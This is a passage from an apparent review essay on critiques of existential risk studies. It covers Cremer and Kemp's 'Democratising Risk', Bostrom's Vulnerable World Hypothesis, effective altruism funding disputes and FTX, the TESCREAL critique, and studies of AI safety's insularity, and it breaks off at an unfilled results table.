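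Schubert and colleagues also tested a version of Parfit's comparison in which the first disaster kills 80 per cent of people instead of 99. Most participants saw a bigger difference between no disaster and 80 per cent dead than between 80 per cent dead and everyone dead, the opposite of Parfit's judgement. The researchers concluded that people focus on the immediate deaths and suffering. More participants found extinction uniquely bad when asked to consider the long-term consequences, and participants also found it uniquely bad when it meant losing a utopian future.

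Later research included China. In *How important is the end of humanity?*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2024) found that people in the United States and China saw preventing extinction as a priority, though not above every other issue. According to *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, a version of the same research, 68.6 per cent of American and 69.9 per cent of Chinese respondents said that extinction within a hundred years would be bad. Fewer than one in ten in either country said it would be good, and the rest said neither. In the peer-reviewed version, *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent.

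These answers don't match what total utilitarianism implies. On that view, a 5 per cent risk of losing at least 10¹⁶ future lives would outweigh almost everything else a government does. But people don't care only about those now alive. In a research poster, *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues report that people preferred a small population lasting a long time, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a larger one with a shorter future. People seem to value humanity's continuation as well as the amount of happiness in it.

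The surveys support Cremer and Kemp's claim that most people don't reason about extinction as the field's founders did. They are weaker evidence about the rest of the techno-utopian approach. Researchers could test the rest by asking people about the peaceful society that never reaches technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp are probably right that many people would not think it as bad as extinction.

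### Does it matter if a view is unpopular?

Cremer and Kemp argue that it is risky to rely on one unusual moral view when nobody knows which moral theory is right, especially if the people who hold it want to influence what happens to everyone else. They accept that a view's popularity is no evidence of whether it is true. Opponents of slavery, for example, were once a minority.

Some of the philosophers they criticise deal with moral uncertainty differently, by weighting each theory by how likely it is to be true. Cremer and Kemp object that total utilitarianism then tends to dominate the result anyway. Suppose you are 99 per cent sure that only the eight billion people now alive matter, and you give total utilitarianism the remaining 1 per cent. On Bostrom's cautious figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, total utilitarianism adds 0.01 × 10¹⁶, or 10¹⁴, lives to the expected loss from extinction.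 That is more than 12,000 times the roughly 8 × 10⁹ lives added by the theory you favour.

The calculation assumes that the two moral theories measure value in the same units, which Cremer and Kemp doubt. Someone who accepts that assumption can defend the result, but can't also claim that the method is fair to every moral view.

Cremer and Kemp argue that the field's scholars were deliberately gaining influence, in reply to the possible objection that scholars only write papers and don't make decisions. A report by the UN Secretary-General had mentioned existential risks, Britain's prime minister Boris Johnson had referred to Ord, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was passing the field's advice to the British government. Their argument about representation is convincing for advice of this kind, but less so for a philosopher who is only trying to find out whether total utilitarianism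 is true.

### The circle in Ord's plan

Ord's definition avoids Bostrom's commitment to technological maturity by referring only to humanity's "potential", which the Long Reflection would later define. Cremer and Kemp find this circular. Ord wants humanity to reach "existential security", a state in which existential risks are low, before starting the Long Reflection. To know whether the risks are low, people must know which outcomes would be existential catastrophes. That depends on what humanity's potential is, which they won't know until after the Long Reflection.

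Ord has a good reply for the clearest cases. He treats humanity's potential as the whole set of possible futures, and extinction removes all of them, so people can agree to prevent it without first agreeing on which future is best. Cremer and Kemp largely accept this, and they also accept that some other events, such as an asteroid strike, would remove many good options on almost any view.

The reply does not work when preventing one loss causes another. Suppose a world authority could permanently ban research into machines cleverer than people. The ban would remove what Ord considers the largest risk but also, to a transhumanist, much of what makes the future worth having. Counting the futures that stay open would not settle whether to impose the ban, because many people would be glad to lose some of the futures it would close. The authority would have to compare the value of those futures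 before the Long Reflection had begun. It could let later generations lift the ban, but even a temporary ban has drawbacks that people would judge differently.

Cremer and Kemp also think that Ord's neutral wording hides his values. The last chapter of *The Precipice* discusses settling the galaxy at length. Ord counts the permanent loss of agriculture as an existential catastrophe, but Cremer and Kemp say he doesn't explain why a future without it would have so much less potential. People who care most about freedom or equality might not mind such a future. Ord could reply that hunter-gatherers can't deflect asteroids, but that is a reason to fear their eventual extinction rather than their way of life. Cremer and Kemp prefer Bostrom's definition in one respect, because its values are explicit and readers can see what they are being asked to accept.

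Ord doesn't rest his case on utilitarianism alone. He also appeals to what we owe other generations and to the virtues a civilisation should have. Cremer and Kemp reply that such reasons explain why we should care about extinction but don't support strong longtermism. They cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who holds that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future births. Ord's reasons give non-utilitarians enough grounds to take extinction seriously, but they don't show that preventing it should come before every present need. Cremer and Kemp's objection therefore stands against anyone who claims that it should.

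Cremer and Kemp also complain that the definitions are too vague for a risk assessment that other people could repeat. The definitions don't specify how much of humanity's potential an event must destroy, or how sure we must be that the loss is permanent, so two researchers could agree on every fact about a danger and still classify it differently.

### Four subjects instead of one

To deal with these problems, Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the field's work into four subjects. The table applies them to an engineered pandemic.

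| Subject | Question |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | How likely is a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity? |
| Extinction risk | How much do such pandemics add to the chance that nobody survives? |
| Extinction ethics | If nobody survived, what would make that bad? |
| Existential ethics | Would it be acceptable to watch every biologist permanently in order to prevent it? |

Scientists can work on the first two before philosophers resolve the others. Suppose they find a one in 100 chance that a pandemic kills a tenth of humanity and a one in 10,000 chance that one kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, the expected deaths are 8 million from the smaller disaster and 800,000 from extinction. People who count only those deaths should worry more about the smaller disaster. For those who also count 10¹⁶ future lives, the expected loss from extinction is 10¹² lives, 125,000 times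 that from the smaller disaster. Both groups can use the same probabilities, so their disagreement is clearly about ethics.

The division works less well for a permanent worldwide dictatorship that kills few people. Someone working on existential ethics could explain why it would be terrible, but someone else would have to estimate how likely it is. That estimate falls outside the study of extinction risk, and it belongs to the study of catastrophic risk only if a catastrophe can happen without mass deaths. Cremer and Kemp suggest starting with dystopias that most theories of value would reject. Researchers would then at least know what to look for. In the 2024 version, Cremer and Kemp extended existential ethics to cover how societies should be organised now, as well as in the distant future.

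Values also affect the division's scientific half. A threshold set at the death of a tenth of humanity, for instance, counts deaths but not enslavement. Cremer and Kemp accept that all risk analysis is partly subjective, but their division is still an improvement because it lets researchers say which conclusions depend on a view about future people.

To deal with very small probabilities, Cremer and Kemp suggest a threshold of likelihood or plausibility below which the field would spend little effort on a danger. This would prevent Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous outcome dominates a decision, but it depends on how researchers group the dangers. If the threshold were one in a million, they would neglect 20 separate dangers of one in two million each, although together these add up to one in 100,000.

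### Can people stop a technology?

The second half of "Democratising Risk" is about remedies that could make matters worse. Cremer and Kemp point out that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, treats the response to a danger as a source of risk, alongside hazard, vulnerability and exposure. For example, governments might cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a war then stopped the spraying for long enough, the warming it had masked would return rapidly.

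Cremer and Kemp think the techno-utopian approach is prone to such mistakes because of its attitude to technology. Its proponents expect most of the danger to come from new inventions, yet rarely ask how to stop dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp suspect the reason is technological determinism, the belief that technology develops along a path that people can do little to change. Bostrom conjectured that humanity will eventually obtain all important basic capabilities unless development stops. Other writers argue that states will almost certainly build anything that gives them a large military advantage. Many effective altruists make the more modest claim that trying to control technology is a poor use of their resources.

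Cremer and Kemp cite weather modification as a counterexample. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 convention banned hostile uses of such techniques, and research seems to have declined afterwards. They also argue that efficiency doesn't always decide which inventions people adopt. In the early Industrial Revolution, water mills were more efficient and reliable than steam engines, but factory owners could put steam engines in cities, where they could employ many desperate people.

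The weather ban shows that states can give up a line of military research, but it isn't a hard test, since nobody had shown that changing the weather could win a war. The record on more useful weapons is mixed. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. These cases show that stopping a technology is possible, but not how often it would work for one that governments or companies badly want.

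Cremer and Kemp's most pointed evidence is that the field's own scholars are often willing to restrict dangerous biology but unwilling to delay AI. If controlling technology were impossible in general, it would be impossible for both. Cremer and Kemp suspect that the difference comes from what people want, since AI is central to the techno-utopian future and experiments that make viruses more dangerous are not. Another possible explanation is that AI has far more commercial value, so a ban would face stronger opposition. One could test their suspicion by asking the same scholars whether they would support a ban on advanced AI if they were sure it could be enforced.

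Cremer and Kemp also criticise Bostrom's alternative, differential technological development, because it requires people to predict which unbuilt technologies will be dangerous and then adjust the speed of each one. A ban or moratorium seems simpler to them. But the two policies overlap, since Bostrom wants to slow dangerous technologies and a moratorium is one way to do that. They can still fairly object to the choice of policies in practice. To reduce the risk from AI, *The Precipice* recommends safety research, not a moratorium or democratic control.

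If the definition of existential catastrophe includes failing to reach technological maturity, humanity can't avoid catastrophe through a complete halt to technological development. Ord adds that ending technological progress would "ensure our destruction" by natural risks. But he estimates natural risk at about one in 10,000 per century, which would give humanity a 90 per cent chance of surviving another 100,000 years. Cremer and Kemp also ask why people couldn't develop defences against asteroids and volcanoes without every other invention. They are right that the definition rules out a halt, which people with other values might prefer.

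### The "Vulnerable World Hypothesis"

Cremer and Kemp's main example of a dangerous remedy is Bostrom's 2019 article *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were not a black ball because they need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have built one from glass, metal and a battery.

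Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. Some people would cause mass destruction even if doing so badly harmed them. If one person in a million were like this, there would be about 8,000 of them today. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity, a fall in world output of more than half for over a decade, or something equally bad.

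He describes four ways in which the world could be vulnerable:

| Bostrom's name | What goes wrong | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| "Easy nukes" | Individuals can cause mass destruction | Surveillance and preventive policing |
| "Safe first strike" | States gain by attacking first | Global governance |
| "Worse global warming" | Many people each do a little damage, which adds up | Global governance, and rules that states can enforce afterwards |
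| "Surprising strangelets" | A physics experiment destroys the planet by accident | More caution before the experiment |

For the first kind, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officials can send a drone or the police. At $140 per person, monitoring the whole world would cost about $1.1 trillion a year.

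Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says the hypothesis gives a reason for more surveillance and global governance, but he offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of reasons. He warns that surveillance could protect despots and that a captured world government might end political progress. He suggests that people might start with narrower steps, such as background checks in some laboratories and control of the machines that make DNA.

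A discovery might become dangerous within days, too fast for anyone to build a surveillance system in response, so he considers building one in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He admits that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism" but says the risk might be worth taking.

### Did Cremer and Kemp read him fairly?

Cremer and Kemp write that Bostrom argues that extreme surveillance is needed, and they call surveillance and preventive policing his "preferred solution". This overstates his position, because he declined to say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. They quote the item on worldwide surveillance from his article's list of policy implications but leave out the next item, which recommends more targeted measures. Robin Hanson notes in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, his blog post on the article, that Bostrom doesn't claim our world is in fact vulnerable. Hanson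 had his own doubts about the article, since he had seen no data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage and worried that extreme cases would lead to bad policy.

In a note, Cremer and Kemp answer readers who see Bostrom's article as mere speculation. They point out that he published it in a policy journal and promoted the idea in a TED talk, a podcast and a magazine. They say this shows a willingness to consider, and even justify, measures that people would normally find unconscionable. That description is fairer than "preferred solution". An author who repeatedly publicizes an idea has some responsibility for how others might use it, even if he has not endorsed it.

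Even on the most cautious reading of Bostrom, the conditions in his argument might also give little protection in practice. Somebody has to decide whether a black ball has appeared, and Bostrom notes that explaining such a danger publicly may be unsafe because it could help people cause it. A government could then demand sweeping powers based on evidence its citizens aren't allowed to see. Honest and dishonest governments would give the same reasons for secrecy.

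However, the article doesn't fit the techno-utopian approach neatly. Bostrom set the level of disaster well below extinction, at 15 per cent of humanity dead, so that people who care nothing about posthumans or distant generations could still accept the argument if they feared losing a billion people. That approach has more influence on how he treats the alternative, a general halt to technology. He dismisses a halt as unrealistic and says it would also be harmful enough to count as an existential catastrophe in itself. A person who doesn't accept his definition of existential catastrophe could reasonably prefer a halt to a world of freedom tags, if a halt were possible.

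### Emergency powers

Cremer and Kemp place Bostrom's article in a longer history of governments using threats to gain power. Scholars call it "securitisation" when politicians move an issue from ordinary politics to national security. Unelected military and intelligence officials may then take control of the issue, and exceptional measures become easier to justify. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions supported mass surveillance for years. The Weimar Republic's repeated use of emergency powers helped lead to Nazi rule.

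Cremer and Kemp treat nuclear weapons as the closest parallel to an existential threat. Because an attack could come suddenly, the United States let the president alone order a nuclear strike. Richard Nixon boasted that he could pick up the telephone and 70 million people would be dead in 25 minutes. The government also built an unprecedented system of secrecy, which weakened democratic control of the military without clearly slowing the spread of the weapons.

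This history shows that fear of catastrophe can help governments take power from their citizens. The nuclear arrangements are decades older than existential risk studies, so they don't show that the field's scholars have caused this. Cremer and Kemp make the more limited claim that the techno-utopian approach would be easy to misuse. If the future contains astronomical value, a leader can argue that almost any sacrifice is justified to protect it. They also cite Bostrom's 2002 argument for using force against countries that refuse to regulate dangerous nanotechnology.

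They also claim that the techno-utopian approach is especially vulnerable to misuse, but say they won't compare it with alternatives in the paper. A comparison might favour their view less than they expect. A government could declare a climate emergency to protect people now alive, without any theory about posthumans. The idea of astronomical value does remove one limit, because no number of present deaths can outweigh it. That matters more for proposals of very large sacrifices than for the police powers that governments usually seek.

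Some of Cremer and Kemp's evidence suggests that emergency powers don't work. They cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments used more emergency provisions, after controlling for the disasters' size and severity. But governments that are bad at handling disasters may also use these powers more, so the powers may not have caused the extra deaths. Cremer and Kemp also report little evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorism in the United States. Bostrom could point out that nobody has built anything like the system he describes, but that also means there is no evidence that it would work or that anyone could prevent its abuse.

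### Letting citizens decide

Cremer and Kemp propose making the field and its policies more democratic. They want researchers with more varied backgrounds and beliefs, surveys of people's hopes for the future, and assemblies in which ordinary citizens discuss proposals before governments adopt them. They follow the political theorist Hélène Landemore in understanding democracy as equal power for a diverse public that deliberates and votes.

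Cremer and Kemp give a moral reason for this: everyone has a stake in humanity's survival, so experts need strong grounds for ignoring what people want. They also think democracies make better decisions, citing Lu Hong and Scott Page's work on problem-solving, in which diverse groups could do better than groups of the best individual solvers. This work is a good reason to bring more disciplines into risk research, where some answers are better than others and people can often recognise an improvement. It is less helpful on whether future people matter as much as present ones, because group members may disagree about what makes an answer better.

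Finally, Cremer and Kemp see democracy as a safeguard. Voters are unlikely to accept policies that could kill a large share of them, and the two think it "vanishingly unlikely" that ordinary citizens would sacrifice a billion people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a galactic utopia. They point out that democracies prevent famines, and that the public is reluctant to see nuclear weapons used. But democracy protects voters better than it protects foreigners or future generations, who have no vote.

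The public can also misjudge dangers. *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*, an article by the effective altruist careers organisation 80,000 Hours, discusses a survey in which Americans' ideas of what might end humanity included infertility and alien invasion. But Bostrom's own 2002 list ranked the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in above superintelligence and engineered viruses. Both examples are reasons for experts and citizens to question each other.

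Fear is a more serious problem for Cremer and Kemp's proposal. An elected Congress passed the Patriot Act by large majorities. Bostrom expects that if easily made nuclear weapons had destroyed a few cities, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A vote held at such a moment would do little to restrain a government. Citizens' assemblies have an advantage over a hurried vote because their members have time to hear evidence and change their minds. But they might not reach the conclusions Cremer and Kemp hope for. Schubert and colleagues found that people moved closer to Parfit's view of extinction when they considered the long-term consequences of extinction.

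An assembly also can't openly examine instructions for making a dangerous virus, or meet in the few hours before an attack. But it could decide in advance what evidence a government must show independent judges before monitoring everyone, and when that power must end. Bostrom's point about timing applies here too, since a government that waits for the emergency will have no time to agree on limits.

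## 2021 to 2023: the reception of the critique, and the critics outside the field

In a December 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer also described how hard it had been to publish "Democratising Risk". She called it the most emotionally draining paper that she and Kemp had ever written. They released the 28th version. More than 20 people had reviewed the paper, and Cremer and Kemp had picked about half of these reviewers because they expected them to disagree.

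Cremer knew the movement well. In 2017, when she was 22, the German magazine *Stern* used her to introduce its readers to effective altruism, according to *The good delusion* (2022), an article in *The Economist*.

### Pressure before publication

Many reviewers argued with the paper on its merits and improved it. Others, according to Cremer, accused her and Kemp of bad intentions or poor scholarship, and some tried to stop them publishing. She said these were often senior scholars in the field. They told her privately that criticism of effective altruism's central figures might cost people their funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. She and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. Some effective altruists thanked them but asked not to be named.

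Cremer added, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted." She was reporting what scholars feared and did not accuse any funder of retaliating. Such a fear can do harm even if it is mistaken, because a researcher on a short contract who believes there is a one in ten chance of losing the next grant may well keep quiet.

Funders replied in the comments. William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, said he was sorry and offered to fund detailed criticism of the movement and of longtermism. Another grant-maker promised the paper would not count as a "black mark" against the two or their institutions. A third commenter wrote that whoever had warned them "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, which makes grants from donations, also wanted to fund critiques.

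Anyone can check that the funders made these promises. Cremer's account of the pressure is harder to check, because she didn't name the people who had tried to stop the paper or say what they had done, and one reader asked her what "tried to prevent" meant. She also wrote that the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism. That may be true, but she was generalising from about 20 people, half of whom she and Kemp had chosen for their likely scepticism.

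Cremer did name one critical reviewer, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Cambridge centre. By her account, he called the paper polemical and advised her and her co-author to concentrate on one part of it and to compare the techno-utopian approach with its alternatives. Such criticism is ordinary in academia, though it was unwelcome. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that he had seen only a draft and imagined that the final version was greatly improved.

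A reader called Rubi made similar complaints, saying that the paper covered too much and ignored both the case for differential technological development and the difficulty of giving future generations a voice in a democracy. Cremer answered that she and Kemp had meant to list open questions, much as a research agenda does. Rubi also argued that it was acceptable for funders to refuse to support consistently bad work. Other readers agreed in principle but doubted that funders could separate poor quality from conclusions they disliked. Rejected applicants usually can't tell which of the two was the reason.

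### Cremer's reforms

Cremer blamed the movement's structure rather than its members' intentions. She wanted to break up the big funding bodies and make organisations less dependent on effective altruist money and technology billionaires. She also wanted ordinary members to have more control over how money is distributed, and some of it to go to critics. She asked for whistle-blower protection and for openness about funding decisions and the movement's leaders' forum. She called for academically credible work from a wider range of disciplines and less glorifying of individual thinkers. She thought people were too quick to call information hazardous and keep it secret.

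She later sorted her ideas into two groups. She was fairly sure of the first group, and wanted the movement to hire someone full time to work out the options and carry one out. She thought the others needed more research first.

One forum reader sympathised with some of these aims but asked how they would work. The reader asked who could break up the big funders, since most are private foundations. Whistle-blower rules usually apply within one organisation, while effective altruism is spread across many. Some information is dangerous, such as a method for making a deadly virus, and Cremer's list did not say how to handle it. A later forum post raised another objection in its title, "The EA community does not own its donors' money". Critiques of EA (2023), a podcast that interviewed Cremer and Kemp, linked to the post from the episode's page.

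Donors can still give up some control voluntarily. Suppose one foundation supplies 80 per cent of a field's money and hands a tenth of its budget to an independent panel. The panel then controls 8 per cent of the field's money and the foundation 72 per cent. A scholar who has offended the foundation can apply to the panel instead, though most of the field still depends on a single donor.

### The collapse of FTX

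In 2022 longtermist causes gained a second very large donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who had become a billionaire through his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. He committed large sums through the FTX Future Fund. FTX went bankrupt that November, and the Future Fund dissolved, leaving many of its promised grants unpaid. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

The collapse supported Cremer's warning about relying on a few rich donors, since grantees lost money for reasons unrelated to their work. It also left Open Philanthropy more dominant, and scholars afraid of offending it had one fewer other funder to turn to.

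The day after the bankruptcy, a forum post linking to Cremer's post called for an independent investigator to find out whether leading effective altruists had known about the likely fraud. MacAskill, who had advised the Future Fund, wrote that he would "have much to reflect on" if FTX had misused funds. Quartz reported his remark and Cremer's concern that people who receive effective altruist money may be scared to criticise the movement.

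Cremer returned to the subject in *How effective altruists ignored risk* (January 2023), an article for the news site Vox. She described existential risk as a field "funded, populated, and driven by EAs", and said that by 2021 much of its methodology had made no sense to her and Kemp. She thought effective altruists had found ways to get their ideas past institutional barriers that exist to restrain favouritism and bias, and that rigour and fairness would eventually suffer as a result.

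In a forum thread that Milan Griffes (2023) started about the article, one reader pointed out that Cremer did not treat longtermism or utilitarianism as the main cause of what Bankman-Fried had done. In Cremer's view, a movement with quite different ethics could make the same mistake if it had equally weak oversight.

The collapse of FTX is better evidence for some of her reforms than for others. Grantees would have been less exposed to it if there had been more donors. Whistle-blower protection inside charities might not have uncovered fraud at a cryptocurrency exchange that also deceived professional investors with no interest in effective altruism.

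### "Doing EA Better"

That same month, about ten effective altruists anonymously published *Doing EA Better*, a post of more than 20,000 words. They were responding to FTX and to the discovery of a racist email that Bostrom had sent in the 1990s, but they said many members had been worried for several years. They argued that the movement's new power obliged it to improve its governance, its use of experts and its handling of evidence.

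They also wrote that some critics, to get a hearing, pretended to be very deferential or asked naive questions that raised an objection without stating it. In one of their examples, someone posted a comment giving reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried. Other readers heavily downvoted it, and the commenter eventually deleted it.

The group, which posted from a shared account called ConcernedEAs, knew about the funders' assurances and called them admirable. But its members said they would probably stay anonymous until they saw "costly signals" that criticism would not damage their careers. A costly signal is something people would be unlikely to do if their promise were insincere, such as paying a known critic's salary for five years. A friendly comment would not count because it takes almost no effort.

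Defenders of the movement could also point out that effective altruist groups had twice offered five-figure prizes for the best criticism of their work, and that readers had voted *Doing EA Better* up, by 261 points on one count. Open Philanthropy had also been the main donor to the Oxford institute when Cremer worked there. One forum member asked for other cases in which critics had suffered serious consequences, and noted that Cremer and Kemp had published under their own names.

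Funders did support some critics, but prizes reward finished work, and few people can plan a career around winning one. Published criticism also leaves out researchers who were too worried to publish. If eight of ten researchers with serious objections keep quiet, outsiders see only two critics, who seem to be doing well. An anonymous survey of grantees, or a comparison of how often critics and similar researchers get their grants renewed, would be better evidence than either side's anecdotes.

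In *Epistemics*, an essay on his blog Reflective Altruism, David Thorstad argues that donors push topics such as AI safety higher up the research agenda than scholars might have ranked them. They can also buy prestige for a subject by paying for institutes at famous universities. On this account, donors could determine which questions most people work on even if they welcomed every criticism and nobody was afraid to make one.

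### Torres and TESCREAL

Émile Torres contributed to the field before becoming its best-known opponent. After the 2015 article on Bostrom's wording, Torres wrote an introductory book on existential risk and then the history of the field with Beard. In 2021 Torres attacked longtermism itself as dangerous in essays for the magazines *Current Affairs* and *Aeon*.

One of Torres's targets was a passage in Nick Beckstead's thesis. Beckstead suggested that saving a life in a rich country may be "substantially more important than saving a life in a poor country", other things being equal, because people in rich countries innovate and produce more, so their survival has larger effects on the future. The qualification matters in practice because if saving a life cost $5,000 in a poor country and $1 million in a rich one, the life in the rich country would have to matter 200 times as much before a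 donor should prefer to save it. This calculation does not address the objection to ranking the lives at all. A commenter on Cremer's post who found the passage deeply objectionable thought that effective altruists should treat such texts either as speculative philosophy or as guides to policy, with the caution that policy requires.

A later commenter on the same post said that Torres had originally been a co-author of "Democratising Risk". The commenter thought this might explain why some reviewers saw the paper as an attack, because Torres was already suggesting in public that some longtermists sympathised with white supremacy. If the commenter is right, some of the warnings Cremer received may have been about Torres rather than the paper's arguments.

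In 2023 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven outlooks: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Bostrom met Sandberg among the extropians, who were transhumanists. Singularitarians expect machine intelligence to transform human life, and cosmists hope to spread minds through space. The rationalists are the community around the forum LessWrong. Truthdig's publisher says in *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a conversation with Torres and Gebru, that they coined the term while Torres was editing a series on eugenics.

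The journal *First Monday* published the full argument in April 2024, and DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, introduces it on a page called *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The argument is about why companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most of what people can do. Gebru and Torres hold that the seven outlooks overlap and share their origins, and that the values behind the pursuit of AGI are rooted in the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. They say that many of the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes, including racism and ableism, remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders escape responsibility. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which can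 be properly tested for safety, instead of one machine that can do everything.

Transhumanism and existential risk studies both have historical links to eugenic ideas. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists "dysgenic pressures" among the possible crunches, meaning that more intelligent people might have fewer children, though he expected other developments to make such a slow change irrelevant.

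Critics of the argument object mainly to the grouping. Ozy Brennan complained in the effective altruist magazine *Asterisk* that Gebru and Torres treat very different philosophies as one movement and take thought experiments out of context. The transhumanist James Hughes and his co-author Eli Sennesh compared the idea to a conspiracy theory and pointed to transhumanism's left-wing tradition. The label covers both people racing to build AGI and people who want governments to ban it. Gebru and Torres can answer that many on both sides hope for the same posthuman future and disagree only about how to reach it safely.

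An idea's origins don't settle whether it is true or what its present supporters believe. The claim that discriminatory attitudes are widespread among the people now building AGI needs evidence about those people. But the recommendation to build narrower systems doesn't depend on the history. Anyone who thinks a general system is impossible to test, including many scholars of existential risk whom the acronym describes, has a reason to prefer narrower ones.

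### "Humanity" and who speaks for it

In *Calamity Theory* (2021), the literary scholars Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods describe the study of existential risk as a mixture of utilitarian ethics, statistics and advocacy for a transhuman future. They object to how Bostrom ranks mass violence, and they fault the field for neglecting that some communities face much more danger than others. If an island people lost their land to the sea and their language died out within two generations, a world would have ended for them, but the loss would be far too local to count as existential in Bostrom's scheme.

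A scholar can study the end of humanity and still think such losses matter, just as a cancer specialist can think heart disease matters. The objection is stronger against the claim that preventing extinction should be the "dominant consideration", because the islanders would then nearly always have lower priority.

Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry (2023) approached the field from international relations. In *Global Policy*, they asked whether pursuing "existential security", Ord's term for a state of low risk, would safeguard humanity or globalise power. Humanity has no government of its own, so someone has to decide what threatens it and act in its name. Powerful states are best placed to do so. Cremer and Kemp had a similar worry about emergency powers.

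The internal critics want a better way to answer the field's questions. Cremer and Kemp would still want to estimate the probability of an engineered pandemic that might kill everyone, but they would want a more varied group of researchers to do it and citizens to be involved in the response. Schuster and Woods, who write from outside the field, would ask why this pandemic should matter so much more than one that destroys a single people. Gebru and Torres go further on AI and see the language of safety as part of the problem. Most outside critics also have no grants from the field's donors to lose. The division between internal and outside critics isn't strict, since Torres's history of the field appears in the same Cambridge anthology as Cremer and Kemp's paper.

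### Is the community closed?

Critics on both sides of that line say that the people who study existential risk from AI form a closed circle. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues examined how the circle works in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They studied its online forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They open with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job at a company that builds language models. They conclude that the overlapping groups form one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and that its community-building and research reinforce each other.

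*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposal for research standards, describes the study by Ahmed and colleagues as an ethnography that found a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a danger that everyone would come to think alike. Their qualitative method is suited to studying how members pass on ideas, but it doesn't measure how closed the community is. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out parallel groups such as AI ethics researchers, who concentrate on present harms like biased software. Without a comparison, it is hard to tell whether AI safety is unusual, because most disciplines have their own jargon, meetings and reputations. As Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* notes, the study appeared in the same special issue of *First Monday* as the TESCREAL paper, so it was published alongside criticism of the industry.

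Roytburg and Miller provide some of the missing comparison in a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers. Their 2025 preprint reports high "homophily", a tendency to link with one's own kind, in both AI safety and AI ethics. In the published version, Roytburg and Miller (2026) found that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the links between the two fields. On this evidence, the fields are strongly separated, and both contribute to the separation.

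Insiders also disagree with one another. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts. Many held the standard view that the main threat is a takeover by machines with the wrong goals, but the interviewers found more opposition to such views than they had expected. Seventeen people are too few to estimate how common dissent is. The separation between insiders and outsiders may be weakening too. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a computer scientist calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" in university departments, though she also compares academics' suspicion of the community to suspicion of religious recruiters.

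These studies concern AI safety, which is only part of existential risk studies. They say little about, for example, volcano researchers in Cambridge.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a paper on how the public debates such risks, discusses the editorial alongside a similar article in the *Washington Post*. Both pieces reflect a common argument that attention is limited, so fear of extinction leaves less of it for problems such as bias and job losses.

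Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 from the United States and 1,500 from Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They recruited participants through the survey company Prolific and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

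Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote the headlines, which were real, in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

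The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines on the average rating. An asterisk marks results that remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. The correction is needed because the two researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four would pass a 5 per cent threshold by chance even if none were true.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
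|---|---|---|---|
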